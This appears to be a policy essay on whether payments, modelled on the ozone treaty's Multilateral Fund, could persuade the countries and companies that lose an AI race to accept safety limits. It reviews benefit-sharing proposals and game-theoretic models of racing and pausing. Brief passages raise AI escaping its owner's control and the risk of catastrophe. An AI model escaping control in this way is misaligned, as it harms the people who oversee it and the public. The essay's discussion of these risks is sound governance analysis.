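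As the Fund's work nears its end, it will have less money to withhold from countries that break their promises. The experts expect funding needs to fall to between $600 million and $700 million in 2033–35, about half their estimate for the preceding three years. But the bans on CFCs and halons have no end date, and governments will have to enforce them long after the last payment.

Enforcement also depends on detecting violations, and the Fund's own checks missed the return of CFC-11. Scientists outside the payment system discovered it about six years after emissions began to rise. The ozone layer could withstand that delay because the extra emissions were small compared with the cuts the world had already made, and a few years of them slowed its recovery only slightly.

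## Who proposes paying the losers of an AI race, and what would they be paid for?

Researchers have proposed offering money, computing power or access to AI models to two groups. In return, countries with little chance of building the most advanced AI would accept safety rules, and a close rival of the leader would stop its programme or settle for second place. The Multilateral Fund, which writers on AI rarely mention, has paid many countries like those in the first group, but it never had to persuade a government to let a rival get ahead. Several recent plans for a deal between the United States and China rely on mutual restraint instead of payment.

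### Two bargains under one name

Both ideas are called AI benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) uses the term for any effort to widen international access to the gains from AI. Some of these efforts would be gifts, meant to help poorer countries grow or to give them more control over their technology. Others would be bargains, in which the giver wants something in return.

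In one bargain, a country far from the frontier of AI accepts rules in exchange for help. It may have no company that could train a leading model, but it could attract developers who want to escape regulation elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues warn that such countries may evade an agreement or refuse to join, for fear of holding back their own AI industries. These countries resemble the Article 5 countries of 1990, which had done little of the damage to the ozone layer but could undo other countries' cuts.

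In the other bargain, the leader pays a rival that already has an advanced programme. The payer is usually the United States and the recipient China, as in Justen (2024), *Sharing the AI Windfall*, and a scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The rival would accept a weaker position in a race it might win. The ozone donors were giving up CFCs themselves and did not ask recipients for that kind of concession.

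Countries far behind in the AI race may have less to bargain with than China and India had in 1990. In Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, the United States and China regulate AI together and share some of the benefits with everyone else. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary by a contributor to the scenario, calls this sharing "a nice gesture" but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

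In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give other countries more weight than the commentary does. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. If so, the United States and China have a selfish reason to pay, as the ozone donors did. If the commentary is right, the payments depend on generosity, and a government could later decide to stop them.

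The table sets out the terms of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What they receive | What they do in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | Leading AI states and companies | Countries far from the frontier | Computing power, access to models, or money | Join safety agreements and follow the rules |
| Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | Other countries | Security and access to AI infrastructure | Accept limits on AI training, chips and research |
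| *Introducing Plan A* | The United States and China | Other countries | Data centres, access to AI and a share of future wealth | Follow the two leaders' rules |
| Justen, for competitors | The United States | States such as China | AI for defence | Stop some high-risk development and leave the American lead alone |
| Justen, for allies | The United States | States such as Taiwan | Protection and money | Secure key supplies and tighten export controls |
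| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | The United States | China | Older models or a share of American growth | Refrain from attacking |

### What distant countries would receive

Each form of payment that Dennis and colleagues consider has a drawback. Computing power and data could help a country build its own AI, but that AI might be dangerous. Access to a finished model is safer for the giver, because a company can monitor how people use the model over the internet and cut them off. But access is little use to people without reliable electricity or broadband. Money is the most flexible, since a government can spend it on AI or anything else.

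Subsidising access might also prove unnecessary. In early 2025, moderate use of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a software developer cost about $18 a month, equal to 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. But prices were falling fast, so people might soon be able to afford access without a subsidy.

Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing money through a global fund that AI companies and leading AI states would finance. Alternatively, a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad, although somebody would still have to pay for the shares. Payments would then rise with the companies' profits and depend less on the kind of three-yearly negotiation that left the Multilateral Fund with a small budget in 2026.

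*Chips for Peace*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, contains a rough counterpart to the Fund's principle of covering agreed incremental costs. A coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It would share benefits with its members to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation" (quoted in Justen).

Those burdens would be harder to price than a factory's conversion, because an AI rule may prevent a country from developing a new industry. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether countries should receive equal shares, amounts based on population, or more if they are poorer, but none of these formulas would measure what a country gives up.

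*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Its approach combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The paper also sets out what countries would need before they could use the benefits. Its summary does not specify who would pay.

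Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, ask for much more. Their draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Countries could keep using existing AI. The coalition would reward countries that joined and could impose sanctions on those that refused.

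This mixture of reward and pressure resembles the ozone treaty, which combined the Fund with the trade ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Trager and others that matches the ban even more closely. An international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. According to the review, other states would have a powerful incentive to join if the United States and China took part.

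Plan A and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would both give distant countries material benefits, but less power over spending than developing countries won in London. Developing countries hold half the seats on the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee. The proposed treaty's governing council would begin with only the United States and China, each with a veto, and its members would also pay for the treaty's regular budget. In Plan A, other countries become what the commentary calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

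Some proposals would share AI's wealth without requiring anything in return. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds, set up through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, to make up for low investment in poorer countries. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend in case AI breaks the link between work and income. Such schemes might do a lot of good, but they give governments no new reason to accept limits on AI, because governments would get the money either way.

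### Why recipients might distrust the offer

Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could turn benefit sharing into coercion. It could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction as a benefit. The recipient would be making concessions for something it would have had anyway. Access to AI could also create dependence. Once a country's public services relied on a foreign model, the supplier could threaten to withdraw it unless the government changed its policies.

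Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect AI benefit sharing to strengthen the United States and China more than the countries it is supposed to help. They cite precedents in health and space. Developing countries have supplied genetic material for research in rich countries but have usually not received a fair share of the results, such as products for fighting pandemics. Most developing countries have also gained little from space exploration, although the United Nations called for it to benefit all humankind.

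Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for countries strong enough to make demands, and give India as an example. India is the largest open market for the big technology companies and was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. In 1990 India's bargaining power came from the CFCs it might produce, whereas now it would come from its customers. But if India carried out a threat to exclude AI companies, it would deny its own people services they want.

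Recipients also have reason to doubt that the money would arrive. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. The Multilateral Fund's donors have a better record, but they have had to contribute much smaller sums.

### What a close rival would receive

Paying the loser is meant to give each country less to lose by coming second. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first country to build a powerful AI gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If the winner has to give the loser 40, it keeps 60, and coming first is worth only 20 more than coming second, instead of 100. If they split the gain equally, coming first is worth nothing extra, so neither country has a reason to cut corners on safety to win.

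*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a formal model of two rivals, each deciding when to release an AI that might cause a catastrophe. Because each fears that the other will go first, under some conditions both rush to release even though the risk means they should expect to lose by it. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region". In the model, splitting the prize equally eliminates this region.

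The paper suggests achieving such a split through a treaty version of the Windfall Clause, proposed by O'Keefe and others. Under the original clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Recipients would owe nothing in return, so a treaty would have to add conditions to make it a bargain. OpenAI began with a similar limit on its investors' returns. By early 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, it was reportedly planning to abandon that limit to attract more investment.

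*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on the same model but proposes spending the money on making AI safer. Rivals would join voluntarily and pay into a fund out of the gains from the race. The fund would speed up learning about safety until the "suicide region" disappeared. Both papers assume that the rivals can divide the prize or tax it, which is easier to imagine for profits than for military power.

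Sharing technology can have the opposite effect from sharing money. Suppose that a lagging country has a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100, and that racing would cost it 15. Its expected winnings are 10, so it stays out. If the leader then shares technology that raises its chance to 30 per cent, its expected winnings rise to 30 and racing becomes worthwhile. Dennis and colleagues cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that identifies this danger.

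Justen proposes offering competitors defensive AI and other benefits meant to leave the American lead intact. The defensive AI might detect missile launches, protect computer networks or guard against biological weapons. The other benefits include supervised access, which the United States could withdraw at any time, to general models one to three generations behind the best. In return, competitors would have to stop certain kinds of high-risk development and refrain from stealing American models. The same strategy would reward allies for tightening sanctions and export controls against those competitors.

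Justen doubts that these benefits would be enough to make China give up its most advanced AI programme. The United States might also have to share power, for example by handing over its best models or giving China a veto over important decisions about AI. Unlike ordinary benefits, which leave the balance between the two countries roughly as it was, sharing power would also weaken the United States' position.

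The prospect of payment might also make a race worse at first. Justen warns that a government expecting a reward for slowing down could speed up to improve its bargaining position, much as some developing countries raised their CFC output before the freeze.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which the leader slows down. An American company has built AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to pull far ahead, and threatens war. To avoid war, the United States agrees to develop AI slowly and lets China check that it does. It might also give China older models or a share of its economic growth.

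The United States would therefore both slow down and pay, in exchange for peace. The scenario is an illustration rather than a recommendation, but it lets China bargain with the threat of attack, which no Article 5 country used against the donors. India and China could refuse to join the ozone treaty.

### Plans that pay neither leader

Plan A gives China a different reason to cooperate. Each country would restrain its AI development in return for the other doing the same. According to the commentary, China shares American fears about AI and is also losing the race, so it would welcome "an enforced tie". The two countries would inspect each other's data centres and raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown".

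*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the economics of such a deal. A country that pauses alone may lose its lead. If both pause, neither falls behind, and each spends less on development and faces a lower risk of catastrophe. Those gains can pay for inspections. The agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains.

In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and the agreement is sustainable for about 19 months. It becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows, because a country that cheats can catch up faster and the other has less time to respond. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed values and are not a forecast, but they suggest that money might be better spent on inspectors than on compensating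 a rival.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also depends on mutual restraint. They accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI, but argue that the danger of continuing to race justifies this.

They do discuss compensating companies. If the American government seized privately owned AI chips, the US Constitution would require it to pay the owners. Such payments would resemble the Fund's payments to CFC producers, but the draft treaty would also let companies keep their large data centres if they accepted monitoring.

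### How writers on AI use the ozone treaty

*The AI Risk Spectrum* draws most directly on the ozone payments. It credits financial assistance and technology transfer with making the Montreal Protocol attractive to developing countries. It suggests that economic arrangements could also help countries or companies that AI safety measures put at a disadvantage, which is effectively the Multilateral Fund's role.

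Others cite the treaty for different reasons. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, the 2023 proposal for a joint international AI developer, uses the switch from CFCs to HFCs as evidence that countries can restrict a dangerous technology together. The treaty's members later had to limit HFCs too, which weakens the example. Gan cites the treaty's nearly universal participation and says it relied on terms the parties could check. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for controlling private industry, because the United States changed its Clean Air Act to carry out the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines the treaty's withdrawal rules, which no member has ever used.

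The case against the analogy is that ozone was an unusually easy problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* itself lists conditions that helped the ozone treaty, including clear scientific agreement about the danger and identifiable alternative technologies. It adds that AI moves faster, with fiercer competition and a wider variety of actors. In a 2010 paper, Pfluger rejected the treaty as a template for other environmental agreements, where rivalry is usually less intense than in AI.

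The objection about scientific agreement is strong. By 1990 scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole, whereas Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

The small number of CFC producers is a less convincing difference from AI. *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Gan argues that cooperation between rivals is easier when there are few of them, and that a pause between two leading powers would have this advantage. AI involves more actors if one counts everyone who can improve or misuse an existing model. The number of actors therefore depends on whether an agreement covers chips, research or the use of finished models.

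These objections concern the ozone treaty as a whole more than the Fund. Writers on AI mostly cite other precedents for sharing benefits or paying for them. Dennis and colleagues mention Atoms for Peace, an American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, and international health funds such as Gavi, which pays for vaccines. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* names the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund for environmental projects in developing countries. Justen's main precedent is the Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. But that plan strengthened American allies, so it is no better a precedent than the Multilateral Fund for paying a rival to hold back.

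## Can money make up for a loss of security or sovereignty?

Money can compensate a country for higher costs or a closed industry, but it is much less likely to satisfy a government that fears for its independence, partly because a rival that won an AI race could later refuse to pay. The ozone negotiators did not face this problem because giving up CFCs made no country weaker than its neighbours. Nobody knows how large the loss of security or sovereignty would be in an AI race. Several recent models suggest that two leading states could have good reason to hold back together even without payment.

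### How little the ozone treaty asked

When a country gave up CFCs, it kept its refrigerators and air conditioners and filled them with other refrigerants. No government had to worry that a neighbour that kept its CFCs might use them to attack. Countries stood to lose things of commercial value: cheap refrigerants, some factories and some export sales.

India came closest to raising sovereignty when it worried about depending on foreign companies for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The Fund could reduce that dependence by paying for a licence and equipping a local factory. But if a government values its AI programme because no rival has a better one, a payment can't provide a substitute for that lead.

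### Halons in tanks and aircraft

The treaty affected military security in one area, fire suppression. Armies fitted halon systems in the crew compartments of tanks, where a system has to put out burning fuel within a fraction of a second without suffocating the crew. Navies used halons in engine rooms, and air forces and airlines used them in engines and cargo holds. Some of these uses had no good replacement in 1990. An army that removed halons from its tanks while a rival kept them would have been slightly weaker in a war.

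The treaty avoided this problem because it limits making and trading the chemicals, but not using them. When rich countries stopped making new halons at the start of 1994, their armed forces could keep using halon they had stored or recovered from old equipment. The United States built up a military reserve for this purpose. A hypothetical air force with 500 tonnes in storage, losing 10 tonnes a year to fires, leaks and tests, would have enough for fifty years.

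Members can also approve new production for essential uses. A use qualifies if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative. The country must also show that existing stocks are not enough. Halon stocks were large, so members approved very little new production. Engineers used the extra time to find substitutes for many uses, though airliners still carry halons in their engines and cargo holds.

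The negotiators kept security out of the bargain and did not try to price the protection halon gave tank crews. Every member could use its halon stocks and apply for the same exemptions, so none had to give up a military use of halon that another kept. The Fund paid to close halon factories, including some in China, but it did not pay any government to weaken its armed forces.

An AI agreement could not easily exempt military uses in the same way. Tanks and aircraft held too little halon to seriously harm the ozone layer. In an AI race, military uses are a large part of what the states are racing for, so an agreement that exempted them would not end the race. Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that powerful AI would help with research in general, and that a state could use the resulting inventions against a rival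 without using the AI itself.

### Adding loss of position to the joining condition

A country gained by joining the ozone treaty if its own ozone benefit, its payment and the trade loss it avoided added up to at least its cost of compliance. An AI agreement needs two more terms:

**b + pT + s ≥ c + L**

- **L** is the country's loss of position.
- **p** is the chance that it receives the promised payment, **T**.
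- **b** is now the benefit to the country of its own restraint, such as a lower risk of catastrophe.
- **s** and **c** are still the loss from staying out and the ordinary cost of complying.

The smallest promised payment that will persuade the country to join is therefore **T = (c + L − b − s) / p**. The invented CFC producer needed a payment of 75, because its cost was 100, its benefit was 5 and its trade loss was 20. The table shows what happens when the same country also faces a loss of position and doubts that it will receive the money.

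| Loss of position (L) | Chance of payment (p) | Smallest promise needed (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 150 |
| 500 | 1 | 575 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1,150 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 5,750 |

A loss of position adds to the sum a recipient must be promised, and doubt about whether it will be paid multiplies the total. A loss of 500 raises the required promise from 75 to 575, and if the recipient sees only an even chance of payment, the promise must double to 1,150. A payer that meant to keep its word would then have to pay twice the recipient's actual shortfall.

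Promising more does not always solve the problem, because the chance of payment, p, can fall as the promised amount, T, rises. A winner will pay only if it would lose more by refusing. If refusing would lose it at most 300 in trade and reputation, then no promise above 300 is credible, including the 1,150 that this country needs.

Loss of position also differs from an ordinary cost because it is relative. If the follower loses 500 and the leader gains the same 500, a leader that fully compensates the follower keeps no gain. Both can be better off only if the agreement creates some other benefit, such as a lower risk of war or catastrophe, or money saved on the race. The ozone treaty offered such a benefit from the start, because protecting the ozone layer was worth far more to the donors than they paid.

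Limits on how the recipient can spend the money also matter. If it can spend the money on weapons or its own AI, the payer is financing a rival. If it can't, it becomes richer but no stronger, and L stays the same.

Some governments may find no sum large enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that states put survival first and see being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If a government expected second place to put it at a rival's mercy, L would outweigh any payment.

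### A promise the winner would have to keep

Under the ozone treaty, donors could stop paying if CFC factories stayed open, and developing countries could keep making CFCs if the money stopped. Donors have mostly paid, and neither side ever became strong enough to ignore the other, but one side in an AI race might become that strong.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states may fight even when a settlement would leave both better off, because one of them cannot bind itself to honour the settlement later. Robert Powell, another political scientist, developed the argument in 2006, showing that a large, rapid shift in power can cause this failure even when neither side misjudges the other.

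An example with invented figures shows why money may not help. Two states share an income of 100 a year for five years. A war would destroy a fifth of the income, and the winner would take the rest. In the first year, the states are equally strong, so each has an even chance of winning. From the second year, one state is much stronger and the other has only a one-in-ten chance, so the stronger state can keep the weaker one from fighting by giving it just 8 a year.

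| What happens | Weakening state receives | Rising state receives |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 200 | 200 |
| The weakening state gets 45 every year | 225 | 275 |
| The weakening state gets everything in year one, then 8 a year | 132 | 368 |

Both states would prefer 45 a year to war. The rising state may be sincere when it offers this, but from the second year it has no reason to give more than 8, and the weakening state knows this. Even if the rising state hands over everything it has in the first year, the weakening state expects only 132, so it fights.

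A state that is falling behind in AI could be in the same situation, with racing or sabotage in place of war. The leader can pay in advance only from what it owns now, but the gains it wants to share lie in the future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that the United States and China could agree before the race ends to share its benefits and respect each other's sovereignty. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share power. A loser that waits until then to negotiate has nothing left to trade, because its threat to resume racing no longer worries the winner.

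Patell and Guest examine how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are sceptical of most signals that cost money, because an aggressive government would spend as much as a peaceful one to look harmless. It would have even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it built its AI. Reputation works better in ordinary diplomacy, where states expect to need each other again, but a state that had outgrown the rest of the world might care much less about what others thought of it.

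The size of the winner's lead therefore affects p directly, because the further ahead the winner gets, the less other states can do to punish it for breaking a promise. Fast economic growth could also weaken financial penalties, since a fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a much richer country. Even a sincere promise to share could fail, because the president who made it could lose an election or want different things after gaining so much power.

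One of the more promising ideas in *Demonstrating Restraint* is for the United States to put assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the country kept its promise. This would give the promise some material backing, but the assets might be worth less than what the country could gain by breaking it. A more ambitious idea is to build AI that refuses to help attack another country's sovereignty. Rivals would have to check that every powerful American system had this restriction, that no secret system existed, and that each system passed the restriction on to any successor it helped build, and nobody can yet do all of this reliably.

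The promise is easier to rely on if the lead is likely to be temporary. Patell and Guest note that a rival may expect to catch up or gain some other advantage, in which case the promise needs to hold only until then. Paying in instalments could work for the same reason, as long as the recipient could still cause trouble if the payments stopped.

### The argument from very large gains

The best reply to this pessimism is that advanced AI may create so much wealth that nobody needs to fight over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if AI keeps growing and nobody agrees to slow down. A small share of that growth could make every country much richer than it would be without advanced AI, even if it would have kept level with its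 rivals in that world.

Sharing also removes a gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a state would value a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. This follows if each extra unit of wealth matters less than the one before. If the value of wealth rose with its square root, for instance, the guaranteed 20 per cent would be worth more than twice as much as the 20 per cent chance.

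Power may not follow this rule. Suppose two countries each earn 100 a year, and AI then raises their combined income to 10,000, of which the loser gets a tenth. The loser's income rises from 100 to 1,000, but it used to earn as much as its rival and now earns a ninth as much. This is an excellent bargain if the winner leaves it alone, but if the winner can use the other 9,000 to build forces that the loser can't resist, the loser may not keep its 1,000 for long. That is why MacAskill and Moorhouse pair shared benefits with respect for sovereignty.

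Very large gains both ease and worsen the commitment problem. A winner with an income of 9,000 could easily pay a fixed sum of 500, and might do so just to avoid trouble. But that sum might also look small to a rival that has lost its military security. A share of power would be worth more to the loser, but the winner would have more reason to withhold it.

The case for compensation is therefore stronger for some countries than for others. Many states already live beside much stronger neighbours, and a country that trusts the likely winner has little to lose by being weaker. For a country too far behind to have ever led the race, a dependable income might be worth more than its own AI programme. The case is weakest for a close rival that fears the winner.

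### When restraint is worth having unpaid

A shared risk of catastrophe could make payment unnecessary by raising b in the joining condition. For ozone, b was small because one country's cut protected only a little of the ozone layer. If two states run most of the dangerous AI projects, each can remove a large part of the danger by stopping. Suppose a country values avoiding catastrophe at 10,000 and its own restraint lowers the risk by six percentage points. Its benefit is then 600. Joining also avoids the 20 it would lose by staying out, which brings the total to 620. This exceeds its combined cost and loss of position of 600, so it would join without being paid.

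Advocates of racing doubt that governments see the choice this way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoners' dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and then rejects that case. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers to hold back if its rival does the same. The table compares the illustrative payoffs from each paper, which matter more for their order than their size.

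| What a state does | Prisoners' dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back while its rival does too | 3 | 10 |
| Races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Races against its rival | 2 | 1 |
| Holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Racing alone is worth so little in the trust dilemma because the assumption behind racing also implies that it is dangerous. Advocates of racing say that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and draw three consequences. A rival would have reason to attack the project before it finished. An AI that could defeat any army would also endanger its owner if it escaped control. And the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Their conclusion is therefore aimed at people who already believe the assumption.

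With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than one in two. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoners' dilemma. So the disagreement is largely about how good it would be to win alone and how bad it would be to lose.

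Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which fear of losing overrides fear of catastrophe. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. It goes ahead because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. It could change its mind if inspections convinced it that the chance of China going ahead was below 10 per cent, or if a believable guarantee made a Chinese victory less than half as bad as losing control. Compensation could contribute to such a guarantee, but only if it came with some protection against attack.

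### What the models find when losing hurts less

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how harmful uncontrolled AI would have to be for self-interested states to pause. It sets the value of winning safely at 1. The loser gets nothing if the winner takes everything, and more if the winner's advantage is smaller. The paper gives a state that wins by racing a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

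The table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states, using the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they illustrate. It gives the harm as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| What the loser receives | Harm needed to pause if the rival pauses | Harm needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 2.95 |

When the loser gets nothing, neither state will pause unless catastrophe would be at least 1.59 times as bad as winning is good. When the loser gets 0.6, almost any harm from catastrophe is enough to make a state pause if its rival does too. Between the two figures in each row, either a joint pause or a race can last, and which one happens depends on trust.

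The same formulas suggest that a better deal for the loser matters most to the state that expects to lose. If one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it gains so little by racing that it will join a pause however small the harm. The state behind will join only if the harm is at least 3.66, because racing gives it a chance to overtake. Raising the loser's share to 0.3 lowers that threshold to 2.26.

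This supports benefit sharing only up to a point. In the model, the winner gives up nothing to provide the loser's share, and the loser always receives it, so there is no commitment problem. A pause also makes the contest safer, but the loser still loses position.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies instead of states. They race from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a forecasting group. If one rule set the pace for all three, the companies would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent.

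Half of the value at stake is a prize that goes to one winner. By Gan's figures, if the companies agreed to divide half of that prize equally, whoever won, they would cut the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. The risk would fall to 49 per cent. If speed made no difference to who won the prize, the risk would be 12 per cent. If only one company slowed to the pace of the common rule, the risk would still be 57 per cent.

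These results make a fairly good case for compensating companies. The prize is commercial, so another payment can replace it, and a court could enforce the contract. The results apply less well to states, because no company in the model fears conquest. The contest also matters less if AI is safer than Gan assumes. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule when the starting risk is 75 per cent, but only 69 per cent when it is 25 per cent.

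*Agreements Have a Clock*, also by Gan, does deal with states. It separates the value a country places on survival, set at 1, from the value it places on strategic control, set at 4. If both countries pause, each gets 2.5, and if both race, each gets 1.0. If one races while the other pauses, the one that races gets 3.2 and the one that pauses gets 0.6.

Gan's game has no payments, but these figures show what one might achieve. The follower would lose 0.4 by waiting instead of racing, while the leader would gain 2.2 from having no competitor. Any payment worth between 0.4 and 2.2 would therefore leave both better off than a race. A deal is possible because the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent with two racers and only 20 per cent with one. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, the payment would have to be worth between 2.2 and 5.2.

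On these assumptions, the leader can always afford to pay its rival to hold back. But the payment would fall due after the leader had gained all the control, when the follower could no longer enforce it. The leader might still prefer this offer to a joint pause, since it would keep more than 2.5 if it paid less than 0.7, but the follower would much prefer the pause.

A joint pause does not freeze the balance of power completely either, because computing power keeps growing. At the start of Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader, but after two years it would need less than six. The agreement's limit of about 19 months depends on each country expecting to get half of the control in a race. The limit falls to less than three months if the leader expects 60 per cent, and rises to almost 26 months if it expects 45 per cent.

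### How large would the loss of position be?

American leaders often talk as if the loss from coming second in AI would be enormous. President Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, to reach AGI first. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. None of these statements shows what they think would happen to the country that came second. Winning could mean military supremacy, but it could also mean selling most of the world's AI.

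American policy has been less consistent than the speeches. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that losing the race would threaten its survival would probably not let its rival buy such chips. The sales are not conclusive evidence, since officials may also have wanted the revenue or hoped to keep China dependent on American chips.

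China's aims are harder to read. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign in its public statements or actions that it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Technology companies have promoted that story and may benefit from it, because it gives them an argument against regulation. However, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. This is evidence of a company's aims, not the government's, but a secret government programme would leave few public traces.

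Chinese officials might also be calm only because they do not expect superintelligence soon. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. If so, L is small today but could rise suddenly when a rival's system began to improve rapidly. A price that both governments accepted early might look far too low to the loser a year later.

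Experts also disagree about whether the winner could dominate anyone. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that states would use to protect their nuclear weapons. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it gives anyone a lasting advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning would allow complete domination. If the sceptics are right, second place in AI would be a commercial setback for a nuclear power, and money could do much more to make up for that than for a loss of security or sovereignty.

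Patell and Guest's analysis suggests that a rival might doubt whether AI can give a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it, or whether the United States would use it to destroy another state. Suppose the rival values its loss from domination at 4,000 and puts the chance of each step at one half, given the previous one. Its expected loss is an eighth of 4,000, or 500. Halving any one of those chances would lower the expected loss to 250. Reassurance about American intentions could therefore be worth as much to the rival as a large payment, and might cost much less.

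The evidence that governments increasingly fear catastrophe is mixed. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, open letters from researchers, international summits and the creation of government safety institutes as signs that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. The public is worried, but that doesn't mean governments are willing to stop. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

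The theory is therefore much better developed than the evidence. Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The 15 per cent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model comes from opinion surveys, and the payoffs in the trust dilemma are illustrative. These models can show that a smaller gap between winning and losing makes restraint easier, but not how large the gap is or whether money could close it.

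A loss of security or sovereignty would be difficult to measure, even for governments that wanted to negotiate. Companies had a reason to exaggerate their costs to the Fund, and a government seeking compensation would have the same reason to exaggerate its loss. Its most important evidence would also be military assessments that it would not want a rival to read.

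## Has payment ever bought restraint in weapons or nuclear technology?

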